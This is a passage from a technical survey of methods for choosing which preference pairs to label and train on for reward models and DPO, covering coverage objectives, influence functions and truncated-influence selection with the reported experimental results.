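The matrix $L_S$ holds the similarities between the pairs in $S$. For two vectors of length 1 with similarity $s$, its determinant is $1 - s^2$, which is 0.19 for two Python pairs and 0.96 for a Python pair and a cooking pair. The determinant is the squared volume of the shape that the vectors span, which is small when the vectors are nearly parallel. A uniform draw of two pairs from the example pool contains two Python pairs a third of the time, compared with about a tenth of the time for a DPP restricted to sets of two.

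A developer who wants a single fixed set can search for the set with the largest determinant instead of drawing one at random, which amounts to D-optimal design. Arabelly and colleagues note that this version tends to pick examples along the boundary of the data. The determinant depends only on the selected pairs, so it ignores how many unselected pairs each one resembles. If similarity is measured with plain inner products, the determinant is also zero whenever the set has more pairs than the vectors have dimensions, so large selections need another similarity function.

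The three objectives score the possible choices as follows:

| Selected pairs | k-center radius (lower is better) | Facility location (higher is better) | Determinant (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two Python | 1.41 | 6.2 | 0.19 |
| Python and cooking | 1.41 | 8.3 | 0.96 |
| Python and garbled | 1.26 | 7.1 | 1.00 |
| Cooking and garbled | 1.26 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

Only facility location ranks the set of one Python pair and one cooking pair highest. Under the k-center radius, this set is no better than two Python pairs, because the garbled pair is equally far from both sets.

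### Why greedy selection comes close to the best set

Facility location has two properties that make it easy to optimize approximately. It is monotone, which means that adding a pair never lowers the score. It is also submodular, which means that gains diminish. If $A$ is a subset of $B$, then for any pair $x$ outside $B$,

$$F(A \cup \{x\}) - F(A)\ \ge\ F(B \cup \{x\}) - F(B)$$

Adding a pair helps only the pool pairs that are more similar to it than to any pair already selected, and the number of such pairs shrinks as the selection grows.

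Now consider a greedy algorithm that starts from an empty set with a score of 0 and always adds the pair with the largest gain. Let $S^*$ be the best set of $K$ pairs, and $S_t$ the greedy set after $t$ steps. Adding all of $S^*$ to $S_t$ would bring the score to at least $F(S^*)$, because the score never falls. Since gains diminish, the total rise can't exceed the sum of what each of those $K$ pairs would add to $S_t$ by itself. At least one of them would therefore close $1/K$ of the gap, and the greedy choice does at least as well:

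$$F(S^*) - F(S_{t+1})\ \le\ \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)\big(F(S^*) - F(S_t)\big)$$

After $K$ steps, the remaining gap is at most $(1 - 1/K)^K$ of the best possible score, which is less than $1/e$, or about 37%. So the greedy set scores at least $1 - 1/e$, or about 63%, of the best possible score.

The logarithm of the determinant is submodular but not always monotone. For example, adding a cooking pair to a set of one Python pair lowers it from 0 to −0.04. Adding the identity matrix to $L_S$ before taking the determinant restores the guarantee. The k-center objective has only the factor-of-2 guarantee described above.

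These guarantees apply to $F$, not to the trained model. A set with 63% of the best coverage score won't necessarily produce 63% of the best improvement in win rate, and even a set with perfect coverage may not improve win rate at all if $F$ measures the wrong thing.

### Four places to look for variety

In image classification, an example is one picture, so it is fairly clear what should vary. With preference pairs, a developer can vary the prompts, the responses, the difference between the two responses or the annotators.

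Variety in prompts spreads the labels over topics and tasks, while variety in responses exposes the model to more of what it might write for a given prompt. If the features used to compare pairs come from the prompt alone, two pairs with the same prompt are treated as identical, however much their responses differ.

It also matters how the two responses in each pair differ, because a Bradley-Terry reward model learns only from the difference in their rewards. A thousand pairs on a thousand topics may mostly teach the model about length if each pairs a long answer with a short one. Shen and colleagues therefore compute variety from one response's features minus the other's. In their tests on HH-RLHF, rules that used only this variety did worse than a rule that also weighted pairs by how unpredictable the label was. The researchers also allowed comparisons between responses to different prompts,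 which raises the number of possible comparisons among 500 prompts with ten responses each from 22,500 to millions. In most cases, the reward models learned more from each label this way. However, other reward models supplied those labels, and people may find it hard to say whether a recipe is better than a piece of code.

Annotators can also vary, and no feature vector computed from the text can provide this kind of variety. *Community Alignment*, the dataset introduced in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025), has annotators in several countries. Men are 69% of its annotators in India, but 54% in a subset balanced by age, gender and ethnicity. *From Noise to Signal to Selbstzweck* (2025) argues that annotators should reflect the population the model will serve, and that developers should keep each person's label so that a reward model can represent disagreement.

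These aims draw on the same budget. Collecting ten labels per pair instead of one means labeling a tenth as many pairs, and money spent on another response to an old prompt can't be spent on a new prompt.

### More prompts or more responses

Song, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Data Diversity for Fine-Tuning Language Models in Human Alignment*, used HH-RLHF to test whether to collect more prompts or more responses per prompt. They used two other models to add two responses to each original pair, and had a reward model rank all four. They then compared different ways of dividing 48,000 ranked responses among prompts. With a 1.3-billion-parameter model and a method that trains on whole rankings, the average reward score was 53.8 for 24,000 prompts with two responses each, 54.7 for 16,000 prompts with three, and 55.3 for 12,000 prompts with four. With the same three splits, a 7-billion-parameter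 model scored 55.2, 55.9 and 57.5. In every setting they tried, including a smaller total of 6,000 ranked responses, four responses per prompt scored higher than two responses to twice as many prompts.

The budget favours long rankings, though, because a ranking of four responses contains six pairs. The 12,000 prompts therefore yield 72,000 pairs, against 24,000 from the larger set of prompts, and the two sets would not cost the same if annotators charged by the comparison. The best of four responses is also likely to be better than the best of two, which helps explain why longer rankings improved even a method that trained only on the top response. Both the reward model that ranked the data and the one that graded the results came from the OpenAssistant project, so they may favour the same responses even where people would not.

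Song and colleagues also proposed measuring prompt diversity as the share of two-token sequences that are distinct, multiplied by the square root of the number of prompts. This measure predicted reward scores better than the number of prompts did, but the datasets ranged from 1,500 to 36,000 prompts, so much of the fit could come from the square root. A more direct test kept every dataset at 12,000 prompts. Half of the prompts were the same in each dataset, and the other half were either random or chosen for low overlap with existing prompts. The low-overlap version scored higher in five of six comparisons, by less than one point each time, and lower in the sixth.

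Using too few prompts can weaken the trained model. In *Annotation-Efficient Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment*, Jinnai and Honda (2024) used a 7-billion-parameter model and the AlpacaFarm instruction dataset. One strategy was to label all of a prompt's sampled responses and train on the best and worst, using fewer prompts to stay within the labeling budget. With four responses each for half the prompts, the trained model had a win rate of 58.2% against the model before preference training. The win rate was 52.9% with 128 responses each for a sixty-fourth of the prompts. On Anthropic's helpfulness data, eight responses each for a quarter of the prompts worked well, so the best balance between prompts and responses depends on the task.

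Their own method keeps all the prompts and selects two of 128 responses to each before labelling. It scores each possible pair by how typical the responses are, a stand-in for quality, and adds a bonus for how much they differ. Without the bonus, the win rate was 55.3%, below all three random baselines (57.1% to 57.9%). The two most typical responses are probably near-copies, and comparing them provides little information. With the bonus, the win rate rose to about 60%. When a second reward model was the judge, the gain over random selection was about one point or less, so the case for including the bonus is stronger than the case for the whole method.

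Chen and colleagues compared k-center on prompts alone with k-center on prompts and responses together. They selected single responses for GPT to score from 0 to 5, trained a small evaluator on those scores, and used it to build pairs for DPO. With 1,200 scored responses, accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, rose by 0.6 points with random selection, 0.8 with prompt features and 1.0 with prompt and response features. With 4,800, the gains were 1.2 points for random selection and 1.5 for either k-center version. Chen and colleagues recommend using both kinds of features for small budgets and prompts alone for larger ones. But the results varied by about half a point between training runs, which is as large as most of these gaps. On a win-rate benchmark, random selection did best with 1,200 scored responses.

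### Coverage of topics and coverage of behaviour

A set can cover every topic in the pool and still change the mix of behaviours, for example by containing fewer polite refusals. Zeng, Yang and Yang (2026), in *Online Data Selection Is Implicit Alignment*, tested this for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate single responses and sees no preference pairs. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter model on subsets of about 300,000 examples, choosing the examples at random, by variety of meaning, by a quality score or by high loss. With a tenth of the data, measured in tokens, they found:

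| Selection | Task score | Refuses harmful requests | Refuses harmless requests | Average length (tokens) | Sycophancy error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 67.9 | 81.2 | 9.6 | 184 | 24.7 |
| Diversity | 69.4 | 82.3 | 10.4 | 189 | 25.4 |
| Quality | 71.6 | 85.1 | 14.4 | 207 | 26.8 |
| Loss | 70.8 | 76.9 | 11.3 | 202 | 28.5 |

Selecting for diversity kept behaviour close to that of the random baseline, but it also improved task performance the least. The data it selected was also close to random in answer length. Long answers were 1.07 times as common in the diversity selector's choices as in the pool, compared with 1.68 times for the quality selector.

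There is less evidence on calibrated uncertainty. Zeng and colleagues list calibration among the behaviours they measure, but their results tables contain no score for it. The closest figure is that hedged answers were 1.05 times as common among the diversity selector's picks as in the pool.

The size of their overall drift scores is also difficult to interpret. The scores are 0.19 for diversity, 0.36 for quality and 0.42 for loss, and the formula measures each change in units of the variation between random seeds. Taken literally, the combined movement of every selector would be smaller than the noise, which is hard to reconcile with their description of the drift as large. The scores may still be useful for ranking the selectors.

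The result may not carry over to preference pairs. In supervised fine-tuning, a model that sees more refusals learns to refuse more. In a preference pair, the refusal may be the chosen response or the rejected one, so a developer has to count how many refusals were chosen and how many were rejected.

### What coverage assumes

A coverage rule works only if distance in the feature space tracks differences in what the model learns. In the election pair, the number of electors is all there is to learn, so the model learns something different from a version with an answer that gives 538 than from one with an answer that gives 270. But the texts are nearly identical, so most representations will place them close together, and a coverage rule will treat one as a copy of the other.

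Arabelly and colleagues use the task names that come with many instruction datasets instead of text representations. They give every task some of the budget, and more to tasks on which the model is less confident. They report matching or beating the best existing methods with up to 80% less annotation, but these results are also for supervised fine-tuning.

Spreading labels evenly over prompt categories may not diversify what a model learns, because a prompt's category doesn't always predict which skill improves. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that including more coding prompts in the DPO mix for an open language model lowered its scores on coding benchmarks.

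The pool also has to resemble the requests the model will receive. Facility location weights each group in proportion to its size, so a pool that is 60% code because code was easy to collect will produce a selection that favours code. A developer who has a sample of expected requests can correct this by summing over that sample instead of the pool. *Olmo 3* made a cruder correction by hand, limiting prompts from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, to 35% of the mix.

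k-center needs outliers to be worth having as well. An unusual pair may be the only one in a rare dialect, or it may be a response that broke off halfway through a sentence. Distance alone can't separate the two.

### Noisy outliers and quality weights

Critics object that selecting for coverage ignores quality and favors pairs that a careful editor would delete. *DIVE* (2025) reports that in preference training, selecting responses for diversity alone could make the model less accurate, possibly because it brought in poor outliers. It therefore filters out low-quality responses first, then maximizes diversity among the rest. *Diverse Preference Optimization* (2025), which aims to make a model's answers more varied, uses the most diverse response whose reward clears a threshold as the chosen response.

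The score can also include quality directly. In a DPP, one can multiply each similarity by the quality weights of the two pairs being compared, which multiplies the determinant by the square of every selected pair's weight. If the garbled pair has a weight of 0.5 and the others have a weight of 1, the determinant for Python and garbled falls from 1.00 to 0.25, so Python and cooking has the highest determinant, at 0.96. For facility location, one can add a non-negative quality score for each selected pair without losing the $1 - 1/e$ guarantee. *Data-DPO* (2026), a method for choosing fine-tuning examples, likewise builds its set one example at a time, using a combination of quality, diversity and a learned estimate of what suits the model.

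This deals with garbled text, but a quality score has its own biases. In the experiment by Zeng and colleagues, selecting for quality made answers longer and raised refusals of harmless requests from 9.6% to 14.4%. They reduced these side effects by penalizing differences between the selected set and the pool in traits such as length and refusals. With that penalty, the task score was 71.4, almost as high as for quality alone, and the model refused 10.5% of harmless requests.

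Weighting pairs by text quality doesn't catch wrong labels, since the labels on two well-written responses can be reversed. Selecting for coverage makes these errors harder to correct, because it removes near-copies whose correct labels could outnumber a wrong one. If each label is independently right 75% of the time, the majority label of three near-copies is right 84% of the time, while the label is right only 75% of the time if just one of the three is kept.

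## The case for choosing pairs by their measured effect on the model

A pair can be unpredictable and unlike the other pairs in the set, and still make the model worse. Supporters of influence-based selection therefore try to estimate each pair's effect on the validation loss.

The advantage is clearest for pairs with a high loss, such as the election pair, where the margin alone can't distinguish a bad label from a useful correction. If the validation set contains pairs in which annotators preferred an honest "I don't know" to a confident error, training on the election pair should lower the validation loss, and training on a carelessly labelled pair should raise it. Calculating influence requires the label, so influence is mainly a criterion for pruning after labelling.

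### From leave-one-out retraining to influence

Leave-one-out retraining measures a pair's effect on the model directly, by comparing the validation loss after training with and without the pair, but it is too slow to repeat for every pair. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought an approximation from robust statistics to machine learning. It avoids retraining by estimating how the trained parameters would change if the pair's weight in the training loss changed slightly.

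Let $\ell(z,\theta)$ be the loss on pair $z$, and let $\hat\theta$ be the parameters that minimize the average loss over $n$ training pairs. Giving $z$ a small extra weight $\varepsilon$ moves the minimum to

$$\hat\theta_\varepsilon = \underset{\theta}{\arg\min}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(z_i,\theta) + \varepsilon\,\ell(z,\theta)$$

The gradient of this sum is zero at the new minimum. Close to $\hat\theta$, the gradient of the average loss is roughly $H(\theta-\hat\theta)$, where $H$ is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss. Therefore

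$$H(\hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta) + \varepsilon\,\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta) \approx 0 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \hat\theta_\varepsilon-\hat\theta \approx -\varepsilon\,H^{-1}\nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

Multiplying this shift by the gradient of the validation loss gives the change in validation loss. Removing the pair amounts to setting $\varepsilon = -1/n$, so removal raises the validation loss by about $1/n$ times

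$$I(z) = \nabla L_{\text{val}}(\hat\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla\ell(z,\hat\theta)$$

The training gradient $\nabla\ell(z)$ gives the direction and strength of the pair's pull on the parameters, and it is small if the model already fits the pair. The validation gradient $\nabla L_{\text{val}}$ gives the direction in which the validation loss rises fastest. The inverse Hessian accounts for how strongly the other training pairs resist a change in the parameters. Suppose a model has two parameters, the validation gradient is (1, 1) and the Hessian is diagonal with entries 10 and 1. A pair with gradient (1, 0) scores 0.1, and a pair with gradient (0, 1) scores 1. The second pair has more effect because the other training pairs constrain the second parameter less than the first.

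With the sign used here, a positive score means that a pair is helpful, as it does for Zhang and colleagues. Koh and Liang put a minus sign in front, so a positive score means that a pair is harmful, and several later papers on preference data do the same. A developer who takes code from one paper and a cutoff from another that uses the opposite sign could keep the harmful pairs.

### Shortcuts for the Hessian

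The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has a billion billion entries, so nobody computes it directly. The crudest shortcut replaces it with the identity matrix, which makes the score the dot product of the two gradients, often called gradient similarity. Both pairs in the example above then score 1.

Koh and Liang show that omitting the inverse Hessian can distort influence estimates, using a simple classifier that tells handwritten 1s from 7s. Without it, every training image of a 7 appeared to help with a test image of a 7 and every 1 appeared to hurt, although many of the harmful images were actually other 7s.

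The conjugate gradient method uses the Hessian without inverting it. It solves $Hx = \nabla L_{\text{val}}$ for $x$ iteratively, and each step needs only a Hessian-vector product, which takes about as long to compute as a gradient. Once $x$ is known, scoring a training pair takes one dot product between $x$ and the pair's gradient.

Researchers can also make the calculation smaller by training only low-rank adapters, which are small sets of weights added to a fixed model. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, trained an 8-billion-parameter reward model this way. Each gradient still contained 42 million numbers, which they compressed to about 65,000, cutting storage from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes per pair. They combined compression with DataInf, a formula that approximates the inverse Hessian using dot products between gradients.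 For 100,000 pairs, computing and compressing the gradients took 11.1 hours and scoring took another 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf without compression.

How close any of this comes to real retraining depends on the model. For a simple classifier of handwritten digits, Koh and Liang's predictions closely matched the changes they measured by removing images and retraining. For neural networks, the match is often poor. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced most of the mismatch to three causes:

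- Retraining from a random start can end at a different solution, while the formula describes small moves around the current one.
- Researchers usually add a constant to the diagonal of the Hessian so that it can be inverted, and this acts as a penalty on moving far.
- Training usually stops before the loss reaches its minimum, so some of the change after retraining comes from the extra training and has nothing to do with the missing example.

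Bae and colleagues conclude that influence scores estimate fairly accurately what would happen if an example lost its effect while the model's other predictions stayed close to what they are now. That is useful for finding mislabelled data, but a developer who selects a subset and retrains on it wants to know how retraining would change the model. Differences in starting point may cause less error in preference training, since each run usually starts from the same fine-tuned model. Stopping early can still cause error, and preference training often stops after two or three passes through the data.

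### The influence of a pair under DPO

For a pair in DPO, write $\Delta g$ for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability minus that of the rejected response:

$$\Delta g = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)$$

Apart from the factor $\beta$, this is the vector $\varphi$ from ActiveDPO, with its sign now fixed by the label. Zhang and colleagues put the DPO loss into the influence formula, with the identity in place of the Hessian, and obtain

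$$I_{\text{DPO}}(z) = \beta^2\,\sigma(-m_z)\,\Big\langle \frac{1}{|V|}\sum_{v \in V}\sigma(-m_v)\,\Delta g_v,\ \ \Delta g_z \Big\rangle$$

where $V$ is the validation set and $m$ is a pair's implicit reward margin. The angle brackets denote a dot product. A pair scores highly if it pushes the parameters in the same direction as the validation pairs do on average, and if the model hasn't already learned it. Of two pairs with the same $\Delta g$, one with a margin of −2 scores about seven times as high as one with a margin of 2.

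Reversing a label reverses $\Delta g$ and therefore the sign of the score. Uncertainty scores computed before labelling and coverage scores based on the text don't change when a label is reversed.

Many methods divide out the gradients' lengths and compare only their directions. *GradAlign* (2026), which applies the idea to reinforcement learning, describes selecting data by this cosine similarity as an effective technique for supervised fine-tuning. For DPO, dividing out the length removes the factor $\sigma(-m_z)$, so a pair the model has already learned can score as highly as one it gets wrong.

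The validation set can represent bad behaviour. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) adapts LESS, a gradient-similarity method designed for fine-tuning data, to find DPO pairs that teach a model to comply with harmful requests. Its 150 validation pairs mark the harmful response as chosen, so the training pairs with the highest scores are the ones suspected of teaching compliance. To save computation, the method trains adapters on a random 5% of the data and projects each gradient to 8,192 numbers. It averages the scores from several points in training.

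It is also possible to do without validation pairs if each response has a utility score. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) estimates from a pair's own two responses the direction that would raise utility, then measures how far the DPO update on that pair points the same way. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the two utility scores, each multiplied by the ratio of the current model's probability for the response to the reference model's. If the two responses' gradients have the same length $G$ and dot product $c$, the formula simplifies to

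$$\tfrac{\beta}{2}\,\sigma(-m)\,(a_w - a_l)\,(G^2 - c)$$

This approach favours pairs whose responses differ clearly in weighted utility and move the parameters in different directions. The developer doesn't need a validation set but has to trust the utility scores.

### Finding biased labels

Min and colleagues tested whether influence scores can be used to find labels that reward the wrong quality. They took 15,000 helpfulness pairs from HH-RLHF and reversed 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer response. In a separate version, they reversed 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic response. They trained reward models on each version and used influence scores to look for the altered pairs.

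The measure of success was the area under the ROC curve, the probability that the method ranks a randomly chosen altered pair as more suspicious than a randomly chosen unaltered one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. The other scoring methods, which included the reward model's entropy and the distance from the validation examples, reached about 0.6. At the same false-alarm rate, influence also caught more altered pairs than GPT-4o when asked directly which response was more helpful.

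In a more convincing test, which used the original labels, human reviewers checked the 100 pairs that the length-bias scores ranked as most harmful and found 47 mislabelled, compared with 13 in a random 100. Of the rest, 38 were labelled correctly and 15 were ties. The scores are therefore a very good way to choose which labels to recheck, but deleting all 100 pairs would have removed the 38 correct labels too.

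The results depended on validation sets built for the purpose. For length bias, Min and colleagues used 2,629 pairs in which the helpful response was also short. As few as 50 well-chosen pairs were enough. But when the validation pairs came from another dataset, HelpSteer2, the area fell to 0.620. So the method works well for a bias the developer already suspects and can illustrate with examples from the same kind of data. It is less clear how well it would find a bias nobody had thought of.

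### Pruning a reward model's training data

In *Influence Functions for Preference Dataset Pruning*, Fein and Aranguiz-Dias (2025) removed the pairs they estimated to be most harmful and retrained the reward model from its original checkpoint. They used about 8,500 short comparisons from TL;DR and a 1-billion-parameter model with adapters, which left about 1.2 million weights to train. They used conjugate gradients to estimate each pair's influence on 100 validation pairs.

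Removing the worst 10% raised test accuracy by 1.5% over training on everything, the largest gain the researchers found. The gain was not statistically significant, since with 1,000 test pairs and an accuracy of around 60%, the 95% interval is about 3 points on either side. Removing 15% left accuracy about the same as training on everything. To save computation, the researchers had discarded the original posts, so the model saw two summaries but not the text they summarized. Some of the labels must have looked arbitrary without that text, which makes this a difficult test for any method.

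Plain gradient similarity was better than influence at finding pairs to keep, although it was no better than random at finding pairs to delete. When Fein and Aranguiz-Dias removed the 30% of pairs that gradient similarity ranked as most helpful, the retrained model did no better than chance. Removing the same share by influence ranking left accuracy at about 56%. They speculate that the Hessian matters more around harmful pairs, which contradict what the model has learned from many other pairs.

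Their other results don't fit this easily. The two methods hardly agreed on which pairs were best but largely agreed on which were worst, so removing either method's list of worst pairs should have had a similar effect. Sampling noise may explain the difference. The Hessian estimates were also noisy, because the algorithm drew a new batch of 20 training pairs at each step, whereas the conjugate gradient method requires the matrix to stay the same.

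### Why the middle third trained best

Zhang and colleagues checked whether high influence identifies good training data for DPO. They drew 5,000 training pairs, 3,000 validation pairs and 300 test pairs from UltraFeedback. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B-Base and Llama-3.2-1B, for five passes over the training pairs. After each pass, they scored every pair's influence, split the pairs into equal thirds by score, and continued training a separate copy of the model on each third.

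Training on the lowest third harmed the model, as expected. The test loss rose and the average test margin fell below zero, so the model came to favour rejected responses. With the highest third, the test loss fell at first and then rose, even though the average margin kept growing. Only the middle third lowered the loss steadily while raising the margin. The researchers found the same pattern with overlapping groups that each contained 60% of the pairs.

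Loss and average margin can rise together because the DPO loss increases much more when a pair is ranked wrongly than it decreases when an already large margin grows. Suppose two test pairs both have a margin of 1, giving an average loss of 0.31. If training moves the margins to 6 and −2, their average doubles to 2, but the average loss rises to 1.06. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training on the highest-scoring pairs led the models to separate some responses very widely and, as a result, to separate others less well.

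They propose a truncated influence function that keeps a pair only if its score lies between a lower and an upper cutoff:

$$\text{TIF}(z) = \mathbb{1}\big[\delta_{\text{small}} < I(z) < \delta_{\text{large}}\big]$$

Their explanation is that preference labels are subjective, so the validation gradient is only a rough guide to what people want. In an appendix, they show that noise in the validation set weakens the correlation between measured and true scores, which makes both extremes of the ranking less reliable. But this doesn't explain why the middle should beat the top. If the noise is random and the scores are roughly normally distributed, pairs with higher measured scores still have higher true scores on average, so noise would shrink the top third's advantage but not reverse it.

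Overshooting is another possible cause. Suppose the validation loss is $\tfrac12(1-x)^2$ and the parameter $x$ starts at 0, where the loss is 0.5. Each of four similar pairs would move $x$ by 0.5, and each has the same high influence score, which predicts that the loss will fall by 0.5. Training on one pair lowers the loss to 0.125, and training on a second lowers it to 0. The third pair raises it to 0.125, and the fourth raises it to 0.5, where it started. The score is accurate only for a small step from the starting point, so it doesn't predict the combined effect of the four pairs. If many of the highest-scoring pairs pushed in the same direction, we would expect the test loss to fall and then rise. In that case, a lower learning rate or earlier stopping might recover some of the value of the top third.

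Whatever the cause, the finding counts against ranking pairs by raw influence and taking the top $K$. Truncated influence with symmetric cutoffs also departs from the criterion's original aim of choosing the pairs that help most. The middle third of a ranking contains the same pairs when the ranking is reversed, so this method ignores the sign of the score. It removes pairs with unusually strong effects in either direction, and many of the pairs it keeps have scores near zero, including those the model has already learned.

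### Two cheaper substitutes

Exact influence was slow to compute in this setup. On one H100 GPU, scoring the 5,000 pairs took 3 hours and 17 minutes for the Qwen model and nearly 10 hours for Llama-3.2-1B. Zhang and colleagues therefore looked for scores that need only forward passes.

To compute the loss difference, or LossDiff, they train a second copy of the model on the validation set and measure how much lower a pair's loss is under that copy:

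$$\text{LossDiff}(z) = \ell(z,\theta) - \ell(z,\theta_{\text{val}})$$

If the second copy has taken a single gradient step of size $\eta$ on the validation loss, then $\theta_{\text{val}} = \theta - \eta\nabla L_{\text{val}}$, and a first-order approximation gives

$$\text{LossDiff}(z) \approx \eta\,\nabla L_{\text{val}}^\top\,\nabla\ell(z,\theta)$$

This is gradient similarity multiplied by a constant. In practice the copy trains on thousands of pairs, so the relation is looser. On Qwen3-0.6B-Base, the correlation with influence was still 0.77, or 0.80 when computed from ranks.

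The other substitute is the implicit reward margin, which needs no validation set but works only early in training. Its correlation with influence reached 0.67 on Llama-3.2-1B but fell to 0.06 by the fifth pass over the data. The formula for $I_{\text{DPO}}$ suggests that the correlation falls because, as a model learns its training pairs, their margins grow and the factor $\sigma(-m)$ pushes their influence towards zero.

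The combined rule, LossDiff-IRM, keeps a pair if both scores fall within a middle range. Zhang and colleagues compared the selections using the overlap coefficient, the number of shared pairs divided by the size of the smaller selection. After one pass on Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap with the influence-based selection was 0.77 for the combined rule, 0.70 for the margin alone and 0.67 for LossDiff alone. A good deal of overlap is expected by chance, because the subsets are large. When the correlation between margin and influence had dropped to 0.06, their selections still overlapped by 0.55.

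Scoring the same 5,000 pairs with both substitutes took 5 minutes on Llama-3.2-1B, about 120 times less than the ten hours needed for exact influence. A gradient normally takes only a few times as much computation as a forward pass, so most of that gap must come from how the gradients were computed and stored. Min and colleagues needed about 0.4 seconds per pair for a model eight times as large, compared with more than 4 seconds here. Their hardware may have differed, but adapters and compression make gradient-based scores more practical than they appear from the ten-hour run.

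### Results with about half to two-thirds of the data

For the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues divided the binarized UltraFeedback data into 48,908 training pairs and 12,227 validation pairs. They trained five models with DPO for two passes and had a judge model compare their answers with those of the same model before preference training. The win rates on AlpacaEval, a set of 805 instructions, were:

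| Model | Pairs kept | Full data | Random subset | Reward-model filter | LossDiff-IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 64% | 78.4 | 75.9 | 83.8 | 87.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 64% | 63.9 | 64.1 | 69.4 | 71.5 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 64% | 67.1 | 64.0 | 70.9 | 76.0 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 52% | 66.2 | 68.2 | 70.8 | 76.4 |
| Pythia-410M | 56% | 73.5 | 76.6 | 80.6 | 85.2 |

The paper reports its average gains as relative percentages. For Llama-3.1-8B, the gain of 11.42%, averaged over four sets of test prompts, is 8.8 points of win rate. The Pythia models gained 11 to 12 points. For Qwen3-8B-Base, the text gives 15.14%, but averaging the win rates in the table gives a relative gain of 11.2%, or 6.9 points. Selection also helped with SLiC, an alternative to DPO that stops training on a pair once its margin is large enough. On the smallest model, where computing exact truncated influence was feasible,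 it did about as well as the substitutes.

LossDiff-IRM didn't score highest on every test. RS-DPO samples new responses from the model and uses a reward model to build pairs from them. With Qwen3-8B-Base, it beat LossDiff-IRM by 74.1% to 71.5% on AlpacaEval and by 71.9% to 67.2% on Vicuna-Bench, though Vicuna-Bench has only 80 prompts. A selector that combines explicit and implicit reward margins scored half a point higher than LossDiff-IRM on the UltraFeedback test prompts. LossDiff-IRM beat both methods on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts, and on all four sets with Llama-3.1-8B.

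The pairs the method rejected do seem to be worse. Training Llama-3.1-8B on the discarded 36%, about 17,600 pairs, gave a win rate of 64.3% on the UltraFeedback prompts. Training it on the validation set, a smaller but representative sample of the same data, gave 72.8%, so the number of pairs can't explain the poor result.

The size of the gains is less certain. Zhang and colleagues tuned the cutoffs for each model, and their plots comparing different cutoffs use the same test prompts as the main results. The tables also don't show how much the results vary between training runs.

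Selecting pairs this way takes more training here than using all of them. The procedure makes one pass over the full training set, one over the validation set and two over the selected pairs. With 64% selected, that comes to about 124,000 pair updates, compared with 98,000 for two passes over the full training set. Scoring the pairs for Llama-3.1-8B takes another 2 hours and 14 minutes. The benefit is a better model, and the procedure can save computation only if the developer reuses the selection for several runs.

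### A pair's value depends on the model

The influence formula suggests that a pair's quality depends on the model, since both gradients depend on the model's parameters. Data filters often treat quality as a fixed property of the pair, so that one filtered dataset can serve every model. Zhang and colleagues found that LossDiff-IRM selected different subsets for their five models. The subsets were more similar for models within the Pythia family than for models from different families.

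The effect of a fixed filter also varied by model. Choosing pairs with the largest differences in GPT-4 scores improved Llama-3.1-8B's results on all four sets of prompts, but lowered Qwen3-8B-Base's win rate on Vicuna-Bench from 62.1% to 52.2%. Similarly, in the earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues, the best dataset for one version of Gemma-2B was the worst for another.

Different selections don't prove that a pair is good for one model and bad for another, because some of the difference may be noise and two runs of the same model might also disagree. Training each model on the subset chosen for another would test this more directly. If performance dropped only slightly, a developer could score the data once with a model that needs little compute and reuse the scores. The similarity within the Pythia family makes such reuse more plausible for related models than for unrelated ones.

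### What influence assumes

Selecting pairs by influence requires a validation set that represents what the developer wants. Suppose the validation labels came from hurried annotators who preferred fluent answers. The election pair's gradient would then oppose the validation gradient, and the pair would receive one of the worst scores in the pool. A rule that deletes pairs scored as harmful would remove it because it corrects the annotators' shared mistake.

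When Zhang and colleagues reversed 40% of the validation labels to test sensitivity to errors, selection still gave Llama-3.1-8B a win rate of 79.0% on the UltraFeedback prompts. This was down from 84.0% with the original labels but above the 77.6% from training on all the pairs. They attribute this robustness to choosing medium-scoring pairs. The rule's symmetry probably explains much of it, because pairs in the middle of a ranking stay there even if the ranking is completely reversed, while a method that keeps the highest-scoring pairs lacks this protection. The implicit reward margin is also unaffected by the errors because it doesn't use the validation labels.

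The formula also requires parameter changes to be small. It describes an infinitesimal change in the weight of one pair, but selection removes a third or more of the data at once and then retrains. Bae and colleagues' results concern much smaller changes, so they offer little assurance at this scale.

Ranking pairs by influence also assumes that their effects add up, so it can fill the top of the list with near-copies, just as ranking by uncertainty does. The inverse Hessian partly counters this by lowering the scores of pairs that move the model's parameters in directions the training data already constrain. But the developer computes it once for the whole pool and doesn't update it as the selection grows. The shortcut of replacing it with the identity matrix removes this protection.

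Scoring after training creates the opposite problem. Once a model has learned from two copies of a valuable pair, removing either copy changes almost nothing, because the other provides the same information. Both copies get a leave-one-out score near zero, so a developer who deletes every low-scoring pair will delete both and lose that information.

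## Criteria that combine uncertainty and diversity

Selecting pairs by uncertainty alone can fill a batch with near-duplicates, while selecting for coverage alone can waste labels on pairs with an obvious winner. Statisticians faced both problems in experimental design long before language models existed. Their standard tool is the Fisher information matrix, which measures how precisely a set of labels determines a model's parameters. It includes one factor for uncertainty and another for diversity.

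### The information in one comparison

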